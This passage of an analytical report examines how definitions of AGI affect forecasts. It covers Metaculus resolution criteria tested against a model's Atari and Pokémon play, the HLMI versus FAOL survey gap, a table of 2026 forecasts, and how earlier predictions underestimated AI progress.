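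A run of Pokémon FireRed shows the effect of such reading. Anthropic had presented its model Claude Fable 5 as able to play the game from vision alone. In *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, a blogger repeated the start of that run and read the model's reasoning. The model had written down which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect 141 turns before the game gave it the item. Later it recognised an opponent by his famous line about shorts and tried to recall his team, although none of this was on the screen. The model did play using only the screen as input, but it was not discovering the game.

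*TextAtari* tested three small open models on Atari games described in text. Game manuals and expert demonstrations raised their scores by more than 100% on average and helped more consistently than prompts to reason step by step. Even so, the models scored below 10% of human ability in more than 90% of cases. The result shows that guides can help a model, but because these models are far weaker than Astra, it doesn't show how much guides helped in Krug's run.

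Under the strict reading, a system that plays well on its first attempt would, oddly, fail because it has learned nothing by playing. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) has a clear example. In its Dungeon task, an agent plays the same unfamiliar dungeon five times and must remember rooms, keys, hazards and treasures to find a better escape route. The table shows three of the results, on a scale where the best reference score is 100.

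| Player | Best score | Average score | Attempt with the best score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code | 100.0 | 94.1 | 2.3 on average | +14.8 |
| Best human | 100.0 | 67.8 | 5 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, in OpenCode | 92.6 | 68.6 | 4.7 on average | +42.6 |

Opus 5 was the better player but gained less during play because it had less room to improve. A judge who required a large improvement would therefore prefer the weaker system.

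The easy reading fits the text better, since even Metaculus' original version sets no limit on training material about the game. The strict reading is closer to the reason researchers cared about Montezuma's Revenge. Astra may also be able to find its own way through an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize found that, with OpenAI's harness, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline in games that came without instructions. But that result doesn't show how Astra got through the pyramid in Montezuma's Revenge.

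A judge might also ask whether the model has to keep what it learned. Playing a game does not change a commercial model's weights, so without its notes it would start the next session where it started the first. The criterion doesn't mention lasting memory, and it would be hard to read that requirement into the word "learn" alone.

### One unified system

Astra has a much better claim to be a single system than any earlier program that did well at the game. The same model can solve mathematics problems and hold a conversation. It can also describe what it sees on the screen, which Aguirre gave as an example of what he meant by "unified".

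The software around the model is unlikely to change this if it only takes screenshots, pauses the game and presses buttons. It would be different if that software planned Joe's route. Astra is also an excellent programmer, so it could write a search program like Go-Explore and let that play instead. A judge would then have to decide whether that counts as Astra learning the game.

Sasso and colleagues studied a combination that would be easier to reject. A vision-language model guided a separate reinforcement-learning program early in its training, and that program then played without the model's help. This can be a sensible way to train a player with quick reactions, but the resulting program could not explain an SAT answer.

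### No ruling so far

The weak question was still open on 26 October 2026. By early December, neither Metaculus nor Aguirre seems to have said publicly whether Krug's run counts. The procedure for settling disputes is a vote by Aguirre and two experts, and there is no sign that they have held one.

The forecast suggests that most users did not expect the judges to accept Astra as meeting all four tests. If they had, the late October median would have been in September 2026, but it was a year later. They may have doubted the run, or accepted it but doubted that Astra had passed the Turing test.

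Krug doesn't need OpenAI's support for his run to count. The question can resolve by "direct demonstration", and the text doesn't specify who has to give it. To judge a demonstration, Aguirre and the experts would need:

- **A log of every button press and its timing, with the version of the game.** If the tester left sticky actions off, anybody could replay the log and count the rooms and frames.
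- **Everything the software sent to the model.** This would show whether Astra received positions, maps or hints along with the screen.
- **A record of earlier attempts**, including any notes that Astra kept and any saved games that it reloaded.

All of this is reasonable to ask for, since CozyBlaze has published the code of the Portal agent. There seems to be no comparable public record for Krug's run. Even with a complete record, Aguirre would still have to decide whether the game may be paused and whether a model that has read a walkthrough can still "learn" the game.

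Rerunning the test might be simpler, with Astra told to visit every room and given only the screen as input. At the Portal run's prices, eight hours of play would cost about $2,300. If Astra passed, the judges could still date its success to September 2026, provided they accepted that the launch or Krug's video had made the capability public. The weak question would stay open until the same system had also passed a Turing test hard enough to satisfy the judges. Nobody seems to have given Astra such a test.

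## How far the choice of definition moves the forecast date

If the judges decide that GPT-6 Astra meets all four criteria, the weak question will resolve to a date in 2026. In spring 2026, a panel of AI experts gave a median forecast of 2050 for AGI. Two forecasts can differ this much because they concern different events, in which case both may turn out right, or because the forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve. Two published dates are rarely enough to tell which, because they usually come from different people using different definitions. To separate the causes, we need to compare similar people's answers to different questions, or different people's answers to the same question.

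### One survey, two questions

The clearest example is the October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which they called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They asked 774 when the same would be true of every occupation, which they called full automation of labor (FAOL). The questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views about AI. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

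Since high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) seems to imply full automation of labor (FAOL), FAOL should be at least as likely by any given year, but survey respondents rated it far less likely. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the survey, shows that the published FAOL forecast reaches 20% only in 2051, four years after HLMI reaches 50%.

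Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the questionnaires that may have contributed to the gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The FAOL question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable.

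The assumption about disruption can't explain much. Suppose respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 if science went on undisturbed, and thought that a disruption would rule out FAOL completely. To bring FAOL down to 20%, the chance of disruption, d, would have to be:

0.50 × (1 − d) = 0.20, so d = 0.60

Few researchers could have thought a major disruption of science was more likely than not. A better explanation is that people were asked to name a hard occupation. Someone who has just thought of one will probably judge "all occupations" by it, while someone asked about "every task" may not think of a hard case.

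Another answer in the survey suggests that FAOL is the odd one out. Researchers estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they joined it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and nowhere near the 93 for FAOL. (A single research field is also easier to imagine finishing than all human work.)

AI Impacts, the research project behind the survey, has asked both questions four times. It published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the dates.

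| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between 2016 and the end of 2024, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 19 years closer, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 38 years closer. In every survey round, the choice between the two questions changed the date by at least 56 years, more than either forecast moved over the whole period.

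Only about 10% of the people invited to the 2024 round replied. According to Portfolio, the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. That could make both dates too late, but it can't easily explain the gap between them, since both groups came from the same pool.

The form of the question also changes the forecast date, even when the definition stays the same. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The others estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 2040 (17 years away) for those who named years and 2057 (34 years away) for those who gave probabilities.

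### Which date gets reported

Adamczewski combines the two questions into one forecast, with a 50% chance by 2073. This is reasonable if HLMI and FAOL describe the same event, because there is then no reason to prefer either wording. If respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast for either one. He is only moderately confident in the combination and would prefer that people quote a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

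He also finds that reports of the survey have mentioned HLMI far more often than FAOL. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* is typical. Its headline gives only the HLMI result, while the text also gives the FAOL date, which came from a question about jobs and falls in the next century.

Later work can also misquote the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap as a warning about wording, but it describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it is much weaker than "every task better and more cheaply". Under the weaker definition, a long gap between HLMI and FAOL would make sense, so the misquotation makes the gap no longer look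 puzzling.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* warns that much of the data from a 2019 survey by other researchers is not directly comparable, because that survey reworded the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

### One question, different people

People also disagree widely when they answer the same question. Some researchers in the 2023 survey were asked to name the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving. The middle 70% of their answers ran from 2030 to 2073, or 7 to 50 years away. For FAOL, the same range was 20 to 200 years. Analysts don't simply average the dates because a few people entered enormous numbers, which raised the mean for FAOL to about 784,000 years.

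Adamczewski found that one large group of respondents gave FAOL almost no chance of happening by 2100, while another thought it nearly certain. The median of 2116 falls between the two groups and describes neither group's view. Better wording might bring them closer, but answers to the HLMI question, which showed no such split, still had a 43-year range.

A forecaster can also take someone else's prediction and assign it a different probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027 precise enough to prove true or false, then gives it a chance of about 6%, while still considering society badly underprepared for such systems. With the definition settled, the remaining dispute is about the pace of progress.

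People who are given the same definition of AGI can still disagree about which systems meet it. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Those who answered "already" were judging existing models rather than making a forecast, and their colleagues, who could look at the same models, disagreed that those models fit the definition.

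### The 2026 expert panel

The median of 2050 comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the experts gave a 25% chance that this will happen by 2039 and a 75% chance that it will happen by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

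The superforecasters' date was thus three years earlier than the experts'. In the institute's 2022 tournament, it had been 14 years later. The two surveys used different definitions and panels, so the change in either group's date means little. But both groups answered the same question within each survey, so the change in the gap between them probably does show that superforecasters have come to expect faster progress.

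The panel's other answers show how much the forecast date depends on the event being forecast. The median expert expected that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The same group's date for AGI was twenty years later. For the software tasks, the superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. An early date for software is consistent with a much later one for AGI, because a system could succeed at software tasks long before it could do the work of every office profession.

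Another pair of answers is harder to reconcile. *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days and independently develops cures for cancer. A system that could do all that would surely come close to meeting the definition of AGI, yet the 2026 answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A few large answers can pull an average above the median, which may explain some of the difference. A commenter also argued that the institute had probably misreported the answers about the scenarios, so the comparison is tentative.

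### Forecasts made in 2026

The table lists these dates with others from 2026. It includes the *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the industry, which gave "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. It also includes the researchers' survey because AI Impacts published it in 2026, though the researchers answered it in December 2024.

| Forecast | Date made | What has to happen | Respondents | 50% chance by |
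|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak question | October 2026 | One system passes four tests, including the Atari game | About 1,800 Metaculus users | September 2027 |
| *State of AI Report* | 2026 | Not defined | The report's writers | 2027 |
| Minimal AGI | November 2026 | A machine can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | Shane Legg | Before 2028 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI | Three forecasters at the AI Futures Project | November 2027 to January 2030 |
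| Any company announces AGI | June 2026 | An official statement | Kalshi traders | Before 2029 |
| Cybernews survey | October 2026 | A system does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a trained person | 103 researchers | 2029–2031 |
| Strong question | October 2026 | One system passes four harder tests, including the model car | About 1,900 Metaculus users | November 2030 |
| HLMI | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers | 2042 |
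| Expert panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outdoes professionals at non-physical work | Superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Expert panel, experts | April–May 2026 | As above | AI experts | 2050, if before 2100 |
| FAOL | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers | 2098 |

The dates run from 2027 to 2098, but differences in definition account for only part of that range. The rows usually also differ in their respondents and month, and sometimes in the form of the answer. Legg gives only his own estimate, traders stand to lose money, and the experts' dates exclude the 20% chance that their panel never agrees this century. The Cybernews figure comes from broad answer categories and a small sample of 103 respondents.

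Some rows allow a fairer comparison. The two Metaculus questions share a site, a month and probably many forecasters, and their forecast dates are 38 months apart. HLMI and FAOL are 56 years apart, but Metaculus users expect everything sooner. Measured from the time of the forecast, the strong Metaculus question was 48 months away, nearly five times as far as the weak one at 10 months. FAOL was 74 years away, about four times as far as HLMI at 18 years. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a stricter definition multiplies the wait, so a disagreement over wording moves the date by a few years if AI is moving fast and by many decades if it isn't.

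The twenty-year gap between the strong question and the expert panel is harder to attribute to one cause. Neither definition is clearly stricter, because the panel's covers every office profession but no robots, while the strong question requires a robot but no professions. Differences between the two groups of forecasters could explain the whole gap, as they seem to for the twenty-year gap between Metaculus users and the tournament's superforecasters in 2022.

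### Headline or criteria

All of this assumes that forecasters use the definition they are given. In the October 2020 discussion in which Jacob Pfau defended the Atari game, Matthew van der Merwe was unsure what proportion of forecasters had read Metaculus's fine print. Pfau suspected that most users were accustomed to watching for differences between a question's wording and its intent. Linch Zhang, whose post started the discussion, had no strong opinion on whether a random person working on AI safety would forecast the criteria any better.

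In early 2021, a commenter on *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread with Ajeya Cotra, used the Metaculus date as if it referred to transformative AI. Zhang pointed out that the question used a considerably weaker definition, and the commenter admitted not having read it carefully. Zhang mostly blamed the question, saying that others had made the same error and that forecasters and Metaculus should do better at making the headline's natural meaning match the criteria. Metaculus later added "weakly" to the headline, which helped.

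Cotra described a similar problem in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The moderator of a conference panel she was on had defined AGI as AI that can do everything the best human experts can. Some panellists expected it within five years, but also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. When Cotra asked about the tension between these forecasts, they backed off and wondered what AGI really meant. They had been using a looser definition than the moderator's.

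Metaculus scores its forecasters, which gives them more reason to be precise than panellists on a stage. But that incentive is weak for a question that may stay open until 2200, and some signs on the site suggest that users think about AI in general when they answer. In October 2025, Anthony Aguirre's question page listed the factors that users considered most important. A Chinese war over Taiwan led with 27 votes, and an AI becoming a student at a Viennese arts university, evidently a joke, had 22. None of the five factors displayed mentioned the Turing test, the Winograd sentences, the SAT or Montezuma's Revenge.

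The old limit on SAT papers provides another check. While it was in force, anyone who read it literally had good reason to expect a long wait, yet the median in spring 2023 was less than three years away. If forecasters had been taking the limit into account, its deletion should have made the forecast date earlier, but the date was more than a year later in the June 2026 copy than in the July 2025 copy. Neither observation is conclusive, because forecasters may have expected the judges to overlook the limit, and Metaculus may have deleted it before July 2025.

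Sudden moves after a model's release look like better evidence than they are. The weak question's median came almost 17 years closer in the year to spring 2023, although neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 had shown that it could play an Atari game. A reader of the headline would react strongly to those models, but so might a careful reader of the criteria. Suppose she had given each of the three language tests a 70% chance by some year, and the game 50%. If GPT-4 raised the three to 95% and left the game alone, her chance of all four, treating them as independent, would go from 17% to 43%:

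0.70³ × 0.50 ≈ 0.17, and 0.95³ × 0.50 ≈ 0.43

Some forecasters may not be answering either version of the question. Pfau had noticed people "piling in on the median" on some questions. Pablo Stafforini replied that users with little time might sensibly defer to it. Pfau accepted that copying usually improves an individual's forecast, but objected that it dilutes the views of informed people who disagree and makes the median look better supported than it is. Someone can copy the median without reading the criteria, so having 1,800 forecasters does not mean that 1,800 people interpreted the question independently.

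If users answer different versions of the question, the combined date may not be the forecast for any version. For example, half might see a 70% chance that the written criteria will be met by 2030, while the other half see a 30% chance that their own idea of AGI will be achieved by then. A simple average gives 50%, so the published median is 2030. The first group expects its event earlier than that and the second group later.

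### Questions that inherit the definition

Metaculus has built other questions on top of its AGI questions, and doubts about the definition also apply to them. One is how many months will pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In October 2025, the median forecast from 332 forecasters was 32.8 months, with quartiles of about 9 and 135. A year later, the median was 28.1.

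The interval between weak AGI and superintelligence depends on which system counts as weak AGI, even if the course of AI is the same. If superintelligence arrives in January 2030 and the judges date weak AGI to Astra's release in September 2026, the interval is 40 months. If they reject Astra and no system qualifies until September 2028, it is 16 months. A forecaster who privately counts GPT-4 as weak AGI would start from March 2023 and get 82 months.

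This makes changes in the median hard to interpret. The fall from 32.8 to 28.1 months might mean that forecasters now expect AI to improve faster once it is weakly general, or that they expect the weak question to resolve later relative to everything else, because nobody has given a capable model the right tests. Safety researchers would conclude from the first that society has less time to prepare after a warning, and from the second only that the warning comes late.

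Adding the 28.1 months to the weak question's median puts superintelligence ten months before the strong question's date. In October 2025 the same sum gave July 2030, nearly three years before the strong question's date of June 2033. Expectations about robots may explain part of this, but it is at least as likely that many forecasters had not compared the three sets of criteria.

Other questions are about the world "five years after AGI", but their headlines don't specify which definition of AGI they use. The October 2026 medians put that date at September 2032 for the weak question and November 2035 for the strong one. The median forecast for the share of Americans in work five years after AGI is 39.7%, with quartiles of 17.7% and 55.6%. The range may be this wide because some of the 28 forecasters had in mind a chatbot that plays Atari and others a machine that does every job. They may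 also disagree about what the same machine would do to employment.

Five years after AGI, 35 forecasters expect the world economy to be growing by 7.4% a year, and their upper quartile is 11.6%. Both figures are far above the usual 3% but well below the 30% that one definition of transformative AI requires. These forecasters therefore don't expect an economic revolution to arrive at the same time as AGI.

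A vague definition of AGI affects some questions less. Metaculus users give an 87% chance that a group within a for-profit corporation will develop the first AGI, and an 11% chance that a government project will. Companies lead on nearly every kind of AI ability, so these estimates would probably change little under another definition.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

In his October 2026 review, Todd found that most groups had underestimated AI. The forecasts he scored included his own, which he had made as a member of the expert panel.

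| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
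| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| A famous unsolved mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect |

Todd predicted faster progress on the two benchmarks than most people did, so the typical error was even larger. The panel's spring survey shows the same pattern. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

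Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can come shortly before a very large one.

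The leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd reckons that someone who took their predictions for the next six months and allowed six to 18 months for them to come true would have done well. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, also held up well, with events moving at 70–90% of the speed it described.

These results suggest that the long-range dates in the table, especially those from 2042 onwards, are too late. Those dates come from experts, AI researchers and superforecasters, who have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. The forecasts are also old for this field, since the panel replied four months before Astra's release and the researchers' survey is from 2024. By November 2026, Croxton was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following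 year.

Estimating how far the dates should move is much harder. In December 2024, surveyed researchers expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a Millennium Prize-type problem. It took 21 months, about a seventeenth of that time. Applying the same correction to HLMI, which the survey put 18 years away, would give early 2026, when machines couldn't do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI progressed unusually fast in mathematics, and a correction based on that one field doesn't apply to others such as plumbing.

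The same survey also contains an oddity that should lower our confidence in its dates. Researchers expected machines to do every task better than human workers by 2042, but to solve a famous open problem in mathematics only around 2054. It seems more likely that respondents were again giving different answers to overlapping questions than that machines better than every living mathematician would need another twelve years. The two dates could still both be right, since outperforming mathematicians doesn't guarantee an answer to any particular problem.

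Scoring long-range forecasts so soon also introduces a bias. A prediction for 2054 can be shown to be too late before that year, as this one was, but it can't be shown to be too early until then. Any list of long-range predictions settled by 2026 will therefore consist mostly of events that came sooner than expected. The forecasts for the end of 2025 don't have this problem, because that date has passed, and they were mostly too slow as well.

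Forecasters correctly predicted that the economy would look much as before, which matters for definitions that require jobs to disappear. The Metaculus community has sometimes expected progress too early, most clearly on the record score at Montezuma's Revenge. The direction of the error seems to depend on how much effort went into improving AI at the task, since AI beat expectations in mathematics and programming, which companies were working hard to improve, and fell short on the neglected Atari record.

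The method of combining forecasts also matters. Metaculus's own prediction gave more weight to users with better records. On the 13 AI questions that Vasco Grilo scored in the comments on Leong's post, it had a Brier score of 0.107, far better than the community prediction's 0.254. Newspapers quote the community's dates for AGI.
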